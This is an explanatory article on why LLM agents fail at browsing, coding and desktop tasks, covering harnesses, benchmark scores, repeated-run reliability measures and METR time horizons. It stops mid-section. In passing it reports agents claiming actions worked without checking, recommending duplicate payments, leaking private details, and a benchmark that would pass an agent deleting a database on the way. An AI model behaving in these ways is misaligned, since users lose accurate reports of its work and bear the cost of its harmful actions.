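# Limitations of LLM agents in browsing, coding and operating software, and whether tool use and reinforcement learning can remove them

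## What is an LLM agent, and what counts as a limitation?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and most current models also take in images. An LLM agent is a language model that repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and receives the result, until it stops. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that can browse websites, write and run code, and operate desktop software in this way. Such agents now complete many tasks that no agent could complete in 2023, but they also fail at simple office tasks, sometimes including ones they have completed before. Developers' three main remedies are more reasoning before each action, better tools, and training in which the model learns from its own attempts.

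The model only outputs text. Separate software, called the harness, gives it tools, context and memory and carries out its actions.

### One errand, step by step

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to find the overdue invoices in a spreadsheet, check each one on the supplier's website, and save a PDF of those still unpaid. The harness sends the model this request and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured output that names one tool and fills in its parameters, such as the point to click or the text to type. The harness reads the call, runs it, and sends the result back as the model's next input.

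| Stage | What the model receives | What it emits | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the overdue invoices | The request and the list of tools | A short script that picks out unpaid rows with a past due date | Runs the script and returns three lines of text, one per invoice |
| Open the supplier's site | Those three lines | A call to load the site and a call to read the page | Returns the page structure as text: a search box, a button, some links, each with a reference label |
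| Look up an invoice | The page structure | Click the search box, type the invoice number, press Enter | Performs the three actions in order and returns the new page |
| Save the PDF | A screenshot of the finished list in the spreadsheet program | A click at a pair of pixel coordinates, on the export button | Clicks there on a virtual machine and returns a new screenshot |
| Finish | A screenshot with no dialog box left open | A sentence telling the clerk that the PDF is ready | Finds no tool call and ends the loop |

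The supplier's page reaches the model as an accessibility tree, the outline of a page that browsers also provide to screen readers. According to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a documentation page for developers, the labels in that outline still work after the layout shifts, when pixel coordinates would point to the wrong spot. Once the page itself changes, the labels stop working and the harness has to return an error so that the model reads the page again. Some content has no usable entry in the tree, such as a table drawn as a picture or a remote desktop inside a browser window. For that content, the model must work from a screenshot and click by coordinates.

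Grounding is finding the place on the screen, or the page element, that an intended action refers to. The harness can make grounding fail even when the model makes no mistake. If the harness shrinks screenshots before sending them to the model, it must scale the model's coordinates back up, or the clicks will miss.

There is some reason to doubt the last row of the table. In the sample code of Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the loop ends when the model answers without a tool call or reaches a cap on the number of rounds, and neither condition checks for a PDF. Anthropic also warns that its Claude models sometimes assume an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing them to take a screenshot and judge the outcome after every step. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) describes a family of computer-use models and the harness that runs them, using an invoice task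 much like this one as an example. The team's evaluator checks separately whether the agent issued the export command, whether the file exists, and whether its contents match the workbook.

The model usually keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the history each time. The context window is the most text and images that one input can hold, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, has a window of up to a million tokens. Screenshots still accumulate over a long task, so the NorthCUA harness keeps only the most recent ones, summarises older text, and lets the model write notes for itself. In the NorthCUA example, the model uses a note to carry the overdue total from the workbook into the report.

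A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as reasoning tokens, before it answers or calls a tool. Developers can usually set how much it reasons. On the errand, the model might use this reasoning to decide whether an invoice due today is overdue.

Two forms of further training prepare a model for such work. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate recorded successful attempts, such as someone filtering a spreadsheet and exporting the result. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a verifier (a program or model that judges whether an attempt succeeded) scores them, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The NorthCUA Team use both in that order, reasoning that an agent working alone will reach situations that the recordings did not cover.

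### Browser, coding and computer-use agents

An agent can operate software through several kinds of interface. A graphical interface consists of the windows, menus and buttons that people use. A command line takes typed commands and returns text. An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or an action from another in a fixed format.

Coding agents work mostly through the command line, where they read files, edit them, run programs and read the output. Browser agents work on web pages through the page structure, screenshots or both. Computer-use agents operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, sometimes with a command line as well.

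A coding agent would finish the spreadsheet part of the errand in one script, and could check the invoices just as quickly if the supplier had an API. Most of the trouble starts when the supplier doesn't have one. A browser agent can then search the supplier's site as a person would, but it can't open the clerk's spreadsheet program. A computer-use agent can do the whole errand, but it needs many more steps and has many more chances to miss a button. The NorthCUA Team call graphical interfaces "a critical last mile" for automation because many functions are available only by clicking.

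In practice, the categories overlap. Anthropic's introductory example for its computer-use tool also gives the model a command line and a text editor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Claude Sonnet 4 installed spreadsheet code libraries during a test of desktop skills so that it could complete a table with a script. It is therefore risky to infer how well an agent can click through a graphical interface from how often it completes its tasks.

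### Cannot, cannot dependably, may not

If the clerk looks in the folder and finds no correct PDF, there are three quite different explanations.

The agent may be unable to do the task. Suppose the supplier's site displays its invoice table as an image, and the model misreads the tiny dates every time, even after zooming in. Every list it produces would then be wrong, however many times it tried. This is a limit of capability, meaning the agent's ability to complete a task at least some of the time.

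An agent may also be able to do the task, but not dependably. It gets all three invoices right on Monday, but on Tuesday, with the same file, it reads the results page before it has loaded, finds an empty table, and reports that the supplier has no record of the invoice. A reliable agent must be more than capable. It must complete the task consistently, even when conditions change slightly, and when it fails, people must be able to foresee the failure and the harm must be limited.

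A customer's testimonial in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) happens to show the gap. Across about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations, the customer reports, GPT-5.4 succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time and within three attempts 100% of the time. Evaluators call these figures pass@1 and pass@3, the chance that one attempt succeeds and the chance that at least one of three does. On pass@3 the model has no limitation left. On pass@1 it fails one time in twenty, which at one session per website means 1,500 failures, and somebody has to notice each of them before a second attempt can help. (A stricter measure, pass^k, gives the chance that all of k attempts succeed.)

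The remaining explanation is a lack of access. The supplier's site may require a password that nobody has given the agent, or the clerk may refuse when the harness requests confirmation of an action. After a refusal, according to Google's *Computer Use* documentation, the application may tell the model about it or end the session. A more capable model should still stop at the login page. Giving the agent the password also adds risk. Anthropic warns that logged-in sessions increase the potential harm from prompt injection, where an agent wrongly obeys text in a page, file or message as if its user had written it.

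All three failures leave the clerk without the PDF, so telling them apart takes a small experiment. Running the errand several more times shows whether the agent can ever do it. Supplying the password and running it again shows whether access was the obstacle. The NorthCUA evaluator similarly records an agent's errors separately from obstacles in the environment. But the kinds of limit can interact. If the supplier opened an API to the clerk's company, the agent would no longer need to read those tiny dates, so granting access would remove a failure of capability.

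An unfinished task doesn't always reveal a limitation. If the spreadsheet has no due dates, the agent should stop and tell the clerk. OSWorld, the best-known test of desktop skills, deliberately includes impossible tasks, which the agent passes by declaring them infeasible. Epoch AI puts these at about 8% of the total.

### How far the scores have moved

Many familiar complaints about agents date from a time when agents could do very little. SWE-bench, a test that Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in October 2023, gives a model a real bug report or feature request from a public Python project, then runs the project's tests on the model's changes. The best model at the time resolved 1.96% of the issues. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 95.0%, according to Anthropic's figures as compiled by R&D World (2026).

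Better models don't account for all of that gain. The 2026 scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset that leaves out the vaguest and most broken tasks, and harnesses have also improved. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. But differences in subset and harness can't plausibly explain a rise from 2% to 95%.

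Desktop software followed about a year later. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) set 369 tasks on real virtual machines with ordinary applications, such as a browser, a spreadsheet program and an image editor. People completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%. The model struggled mainly with grounding and with knowing how programs work. Agents passed the human score only recently. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists an agent from the company Simular at 72.6% in December 2025, but it used two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and made ten attempts per task. A version listed with only Opus 4.5 and one attempt scored 66.0%. GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% in March 2026 by OpenAI's own measurement. At the time, the news site The Decoder described OpenAI's earlier agent mode as unreliable and little used. By August 2026, Claude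 Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, and an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed that could also write code had reached 90.2%.

So a claim from 2024 that agents cannot find the right button is out of date, at least for short tasks in common programs. But there are several problems with concluding from these scores that agents now use computers better than people do.

The comparison with people is loose because the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. The human score of 72.4% comes from the original OSWorld paper, according to OpenAI's footnote, while GPT-5.4 ran on a version that the benchmark's team thoroughly revised in July 2025. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld found that the revision changed most of the task instructions, that the team has since altered about 10% of them again, and that another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites. A correction that makes an impossible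 task possible raises the score without any change in the model.

The tasks are also short. Most need fewer than ten actions, with a median of six, and only about 12% need more than twenty. A typical task is to fill the background of a picture with green. The invoice errand would be among the long ones. Tasks in the successor test, OSWorld 2.0, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. Claude Opus 5, the leading model on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, fully completes only 44.33% of them.

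It is unclear whether OSWorld measures the use of a screen. Epoch AI judged that about 15% of the tasks can be done with a command line alone, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. The checks can also be lax. One task asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, but the grading script accepts any reduction, even to an illegible 10%. Like many benchmarks, OSWorld checks only the final state of the machine. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* points out that, under this kind of grading, a coding agent could delete a database on its way to the right answer and still pass.

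According to the same post, a score depends on the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring method. OSWorld results support this. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% when allowed 15 steps and 62.9% when allowed 100. In figures OpenAI published in March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 64.7% to 74.0% once the harness stopped reducing the resolution of its screenshots. A nine-point gap between two models might therefore come only from a difference in their harnesses.

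Access hardly affects the results, because the testers prepare the machine and supply its password. Testers tend to drop tasks that need real accounts. For example, most evaluations leave out the eight OSWorld tasks that need Google Drive, because the accounts are too troublesome to set up.

The leaderboard lists the number of runs behind each score. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% comes from a single run, so it doesn't measure reliability, meaning which of its successes the agent would repeat on a second run.

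## Why does an agent that succeeds once fail on the next try?

An agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, even with the same model, instruction and starting files. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task, using a harness called Agent S3. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% on all ten runs. It completed the 42% in between on some runs and failed them on others, so a single run could give either result.

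### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose a tester runs an agent n times on one task, and c of those runs succeed. The tester can estimate three probabilities from n and c, then average each one over all the tasks in the benchmark. In the table, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs.

| Measure | Chance it estimates | Estimate for one task | Example: 3 successes in 5 runs, k = 2 |
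|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | One attempt succeeds | c / n | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts succeeds | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) | 1 − 1/10 = 0.90 |
| pass^k | All k attempts succeed | C(c, k) / C(n, k) | 3/10 = 0.30 |

Five runs form ten pairs. If three runs succeed, both runs succeed in three of the pairs and both fail in one, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. Squaring the success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36, which is too high because squaring allows the same successful run to be picked twice.

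Pass@k comes from research on models that write code, where tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. It is the right measure when someone can easily recognise a good attempt. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, and it matters more when nobody checks the results. For example, if the clerk's invoice errand runs unattended every week, a single failure is enough to cause trouble.

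As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises, so GPT-5's 36% over ten runs can't be compared with another model's score over three runs.

### ShellBench: three attempts at a hundred errands

The newest large set of repeated runs comes from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026). Its 100 everyday tasks are modelled on more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants, and include choosing a restaurant for a group, replying to a clinic about an appointment, and checking freight charges. Agents work through files, tools and a command line, so missed clicks cannot cause failures. The typical task comes with 188 files, some of them out of date or in conflict with each other. *ShellBench* tested twelve models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning, with three attempts at each task in each combination. One model could not run in one of the harnesses, which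 left 53,100 runs.

GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%. The table compares these results with those of an imaginary agent that has a 62.5% chance of passing each task.

| Result of three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | Same 62.5% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 48.8% | 24.4% |
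| Some pass and some fail | 26.3% | 70.3% |
| None pass | 24.9% | 5.3% |

The imaginary agent would pass at least once in three tries 94.7% of the time, far more often than Astra, but would pass all three only half as often. Both differences arise because Astra's chance of success varies a lot from task to task. It nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others, and retrying changes little in either case. For example, if 45 of 100 tasks always passed, 20 never passed and 35 passed half the time, the success rate would be 62.5% on a single try, 75.6% for at least one pass in three tries and 49.4% for three passes in three, very close to the real figures. Other mixtures would fit too, but they would all need many tasks that Astra nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

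The three scores also give the chance that Astra fails a task it has just passed. They imply that exactly two attempts passed in about 14.8% of the sets of three, and exactly one in about 11.5%. A second attempt therefore fails about 14% of the time after a success, and passes only about 23% of the time after a failure. The average combination of model and harness passed 44.4% of single attempts and passed all three attempts in 28.2% of sets, so it fails about a quarter of the time after a success.

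Almost none of this inconsistency shows in a benchmark's overall score. Across the three attempts, the overall pass rate of a model in a given harness typically varied by only about two percentage points, because the tasks that changed from pass to fail were mostly offset by others that changed from fail to pass.

Some of these changes between pass and fail may come from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and code tests graded the other ten. When Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged submissions regraded, six received both a pass and a fail. An agent that handed in the same file three times could therefore look inconsistent. Human annotators agreed with Sol on 89.9% of 278 criteria, but they confirmed only 64 of the 80 fails they checked. A typical task has seven or eight criteria and the agent must meet all of them, so one wrongly failed criterion fails the whole attempt.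 Astra's real consistency is probably somewhat higher than the measured 48.8%, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

Sol was also one of the models tested. It finished third with 61.4%, 1.1 points behind Astra, so a slight bias toward its own style of answer could change the order of the top models. Sol also helped write the scenarios, and the reviewers used its trial runs to judge whether tasks were fair and hard enough, which might have put it at a disadvantage. The ranking of the top three models is therefore weak evidence. The gap between scores for one attempt and for three is more reliable because it appears in all twelve models.

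Under strict grading, an agent can also fail after making the right decision. In the restaurant task, agents had to choose a place that every guest could reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files they used to decide. They chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, mostly because they did not name a required file. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources and spotting outdated information, Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

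About 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety criterion, such as keeping private information out of a reply. Astra did so in 9.4% of its attempts and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24.4%. Even among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion. Some of these failures could cost money. In the freight task, 40.3% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Other failures were omissions. In the tasks chosen for release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often required a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that never mentioned the school run failed it. The rate of actual harm could therefore be considerably lower than 15.7%.

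### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

ShellBench covers two weeks of one month, so it can't show whether agents are becoming more dependable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) looked at a longer period in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, using files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

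Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats and the order of fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The team used these results to calculate twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

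The first dimension, consistency, is whether repeated runs turn out the same way. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the team's main measure is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Unlike pass^k, it gives consistent failure full marks, because people can plan around it. Consistency barely improved over the two years. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

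Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instruction hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different web search.

Results for predictability were mixed. An agent is well calibrated if, when it claims 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but from a low level, and the models remained severely overconfident on τ-bench. Telling successes from failures is a separate skill. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence after every one is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which results to check. This skill improved somewhat on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

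Safety, the remaining dimension, covers how often agents break rules and how bad the consequences are. Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. The team kept safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

Overall, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge limits to this finding. They used two benchmarks with one harness each, a language model judged the safety violations, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. Where they could, they also turned off the randomness in how models choose words, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The 26 airline tasks are also a small sample for establishing a trend.

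Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, and the difference matters: one may always fail the same few tasks, while the other fails different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that making models more capable would solve this if agents came to succeed every time, but point out that current agents are far from perfect.

Their own formula shows that the objection becomes strong when accuracy is high, because high accuracy forces consistency up. If an agent succeeds on 95% of attempts, consistency is lowest when every task carries the same 5% risk of failure, and even then the score is 0.81. At 62.5%, around the level of today's best ShellBench scores, the lowest possible score is 0.06, so accuracy barely limits how inconsistent an agent can be.

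ShellBench provides data for checking the objection on newer models that the Princeton study did not include. Dividing pass^3 by pass@1 gives the chance that the other two attempts also passed, given that one did.

| Model (ShellBench, November 2026) | pass@1 | pass^3 | Other two also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% |
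| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

More capable models do repeat their successes more often, which supports the objection more than the Princeton results would suggest. But capability does not yet predict repeated success well enough to make a separate measure of reliability redundant. Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full have almost the same pass rate, but Opus 5.5 is clearly better at repeating a success. Luna passes fewer attempts than DeepSeek V4 Pro but repeats its successes more often. Even Astra, when it passes one attempt, fails at least one of the other two 22% of the time.

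### Randomness

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used OSWorld to test whether randomness, unclear instructions or changing plans make the same agent behave differently on the same task. They ran each task three times in each condition. They counted how many tasks moved from "not always solved" to "always solved" and how many moved the other way, because the average can stay the same when tasks move in both directions.

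Randomness is the most obvious possible cause. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. Some randomness remains even then, because the computer's rounding errors can depend on how many other requests it is handling, and a tiny difference can decide between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. One changed token can lead to a different click, which may change every screenshot that follows.

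The researchers removed both sources of randomness by setting the temperature to zero and using a method of calculation that gives the same result whatever else the computer is doing. Pass^3 rose from 0.125 to 0.180 for OpenCUA and from 0.152 to 0.205 for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 0.222 to 0.166 for Qwen3-VL-8B. All three changes were statistically significant.

Removing randomness could help or hurt, because an agent with a 50% chance of passing a task will then always pass it or always fail it, and passing is no more likely than failing. Qwen's average success on single attempts also fell, from 0.329 to 0.293, so its most likely choices seem to have been worse than the mix it usually samples.

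Even these deterministic agents behaved differently from run to run. OpenCUA passed 25.9% of single attempts but only 18.0% of tasks on all three attempts. If nothing had varied between runs, the two numbers would have been equal. The model's choices were fixed for any given input, so the inputs must have changed. For instance, a window might have opened a moment later, or a live website might have shown something new.

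Small changes on the screen can also make an agent less reliable. In a further experiment, the researchers altered the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and dock position, none of which should affect the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557. GPT-5's fell from 0.454 to 0.416, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed.

The experiment on determinism used only small open models, which are much weaker than commercial ones, and GPT-5 requires a temperature of 1. We don't know whether determinism would help or hurt a model like Astra.

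### Unclear instructions

The OSWorld task "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could refer to the open document or to every future document. GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, which was reasonable, but the grading script checked the setting for all documents. If an agent picks one interpretation on its first run and the other on its second, it will pass only once, even if it carries out both correctly.

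To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions to include whatever the grading script required, such as an exact file name. In a separate experiment, they kept the original instructions but let the agent retry up to five times after a failure. In one version the agent learned only that it had failed, and in the other a language model playing the user explained what was wrong. The table gives pass^3 for each condition.

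| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Retries with targeted feedback | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |

These large gains overstate how much clearer instructions help, because the rewritten instructions drew on the grading script, which no real user has. One task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but its faulty script accepts only a document with exactly three entries. When the rewritten instruction asked for three addresses, the agent went from succeeding in none of three runs to succeeding in all three. The original request was already clear, so the agent improved here because the new instruction matched the script's mistake.

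Other rewrites had obvious errors. One included the web address the agent was supposed to find. Another was an instruction to darken a picture that the user wanted brighter. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 instructions by hand, 20 because the rewrite had made the task impossible and five because it had made it too easy.

The feedback has the same problem. In one task the user wants to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude turned off the setting that dims the screen, but the script checked a different one, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. The simulated user then told Claude the exact setting name and value the script was checking for. Retries also need somebody to notice each failure, and in ordinary use the clerk would have to do that.

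The retry scores also reflect multiple attempts, since each of the three runs could include up to five further tries. This makes the original score of 0.454 a poor comparison for 0.632. Compared with retries that only reported failure, the targeted feedback added 0.075 for GPT-5, 0.038 for Claude and 0.138 for Kimi.

Clearer instructions can raise an agent's success rate without making it more consistent, as when the agent had been making the same wrong guess every time. The ratio of pass^3 to pass@1 helps separate the two effects. With clarified instructions, it rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude, but fell slightly for Kimi, from 70% to 69%. Successes therefore became more repeatable for two of the models, but a good part of the gain came from tasks that the agents had simply been getting wrong. In the Princeton team's results, removing the faulty tasks from τ-bench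 raised accuracy for every model but did not reliably make them more consistent.

The clarified scores are best read as a generous estimate of what a careful user could achieve. A user can say which folder to save a file in, or whether a "note" on a slide means a comment or speaker notes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that agents should resolve such doubts through interaction. Their experiment didn't test an agent that asks questions before it acts, though, because the simulated user clarified the task only after a failure.

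### Changing plans

Even with a clear instruction, an agent may take a different route each time. It might edit a spreadsheet through the menus on one run and write a script on the next, and one route may be riskier than the other.

The researchers tried two ways of making the agent follow the same route on every run. In the first, the model wrote a plan from the instruction and the opening screenshot, then reused it each time. They combined this with deterministic decoding in the three small models. Qwen recovered to 0.219, about where it had started, and OpenCUA reached 0.188, slightly better than with deterministic decoding alone. UI-TARS-1.5 dropped back to 0.169. A plan written before the first click may be bad, and an agent that reuses it can fail the same way each time.

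The second way was to learn the plan from experience. Starting from the clarified instructions, the agent attempted each task several times. A language model compared the successful and failed attempts and listed what to do and avoid, adding a step-by-step plan if any attempt had succeeded. The agent used this advice in its next runs, and the researchers repeated the process once. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 0.576 to 0.618 and then to 0.651. Kimi's rose from 0.382 to 0.435, then fell to 0.424.

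Claude's score fell from 0.673 to 0.632 after the first round, then rose to 0.662. The researchers suspect it fell because Claude tends to solve tasks by writing code. The model that wrote the advice worked from descriptions of what changed on the screen, and a script can alter a file without changing anything visible, so the advice may have missed the steps that mattered.

The two experiments used different models, so they can't show whether plans learned from experience work better than plans made in advance. The researchers also supplied the correct verdict on every earlier attempt when the learned plans were made, which an agent would not normally have. Such feedback might be realistic for the clerk's invoices, because the task repeats every week and somebody eventually notices a missing PDF. But an agent that will do a task only once has no earlier attempts to learn from.

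## Why do long tasks fail more often than short ones?

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. The simplest model treats a task as n steps in a row, each with probability p of succeeding regardless of earlier steps. If one failed step fails the task, the chance of finishing is p^n.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 318-step task only about 4% of the time. The 318-step figure comes from OSWorld 2.0, a test of long desktop tasks. To finish half the time, the agent must get about 99.78% of its steps right, or make one mistake in roughly 460 steps.

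| Success per step | Chance of finishing 318 steps | Number of steps it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% | 34 |
| 99% | 4% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 20% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 73% | 693 |

Halving the rate of mistakes doubles the length of task that the agent can complete in half of its attempts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to warn against dismissing small gains. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a single-step test, but it matters a great deal on a long task.

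So far the model assumes that the agent can never repair a mistake. Suppose it notices and repairs a share r of them. A step then ruins the task only when the agent makes a mistake and fails to repair it, so the chance of finishing becomes [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right makes about three mistakes in 318 steps. If it repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing rises from 4% to 20%. If it repairs 90% of them, the chance rises to 73%. Even an agent that makes a mistake on one step in twenty could finish the same task half the time if it repaired about 96% of its mistakes.

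This is an optimistic picture of recovery. Repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong, and the harness may end the run before the agent finishes. The agent also has to notice the mistake, and Anthropic warns that its models sometimes assume an action worked. Some mistakes are permanent. The clerk's agent can export a PDF again, but it can't recall a payment sent to the wrong supplier.

### Measuring length in human time

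Steps are an awkward unit of task length, because one script can replace fifty clicks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

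METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. It then runs the agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, with human time on a logarithmic scale. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

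A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the task and take longer than someone who already knows the project, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do two hours of an employee's usual work.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Poleg's dashboard, which uses METR's results file, gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for the most recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

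The estimates have also become much less precise. METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it passes to estimate its 50% horizon, and the best models now pass some of the longest tasks in the set. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The choice of statistical method also matters more for recent models. Correcting a modelling mistake in March 2026 cut their 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less (METR, 2026). In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

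METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from another news outlet, The Information, so they are less certain than METR's own.

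Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can therefore have a time horizon of a week on tasks that software can grade and still fail at a shorter task that requires judgment.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explains why an agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work less often. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

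Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute that a task would take a human. This is the p^n model with human minutes in place of steps, so the prediction doesn't depend on how the task is divided into steps. In this model, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), where T is the 50% horizon. The chance of success therefore decays exponentially with a half-life of T, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

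The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed more often. Setting 2^(−t/T) equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.322T, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, or about two years after if they double every four months. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

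Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took twelve hours, compared with the 6% or so expected under a constant risk of failure. People may be better at repairing their mistakes. Ord also points out that the human figures combine people of different ability, which would slow the decline even if no individual ever recovered from a mistake.

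Later models fit the prediction less well.

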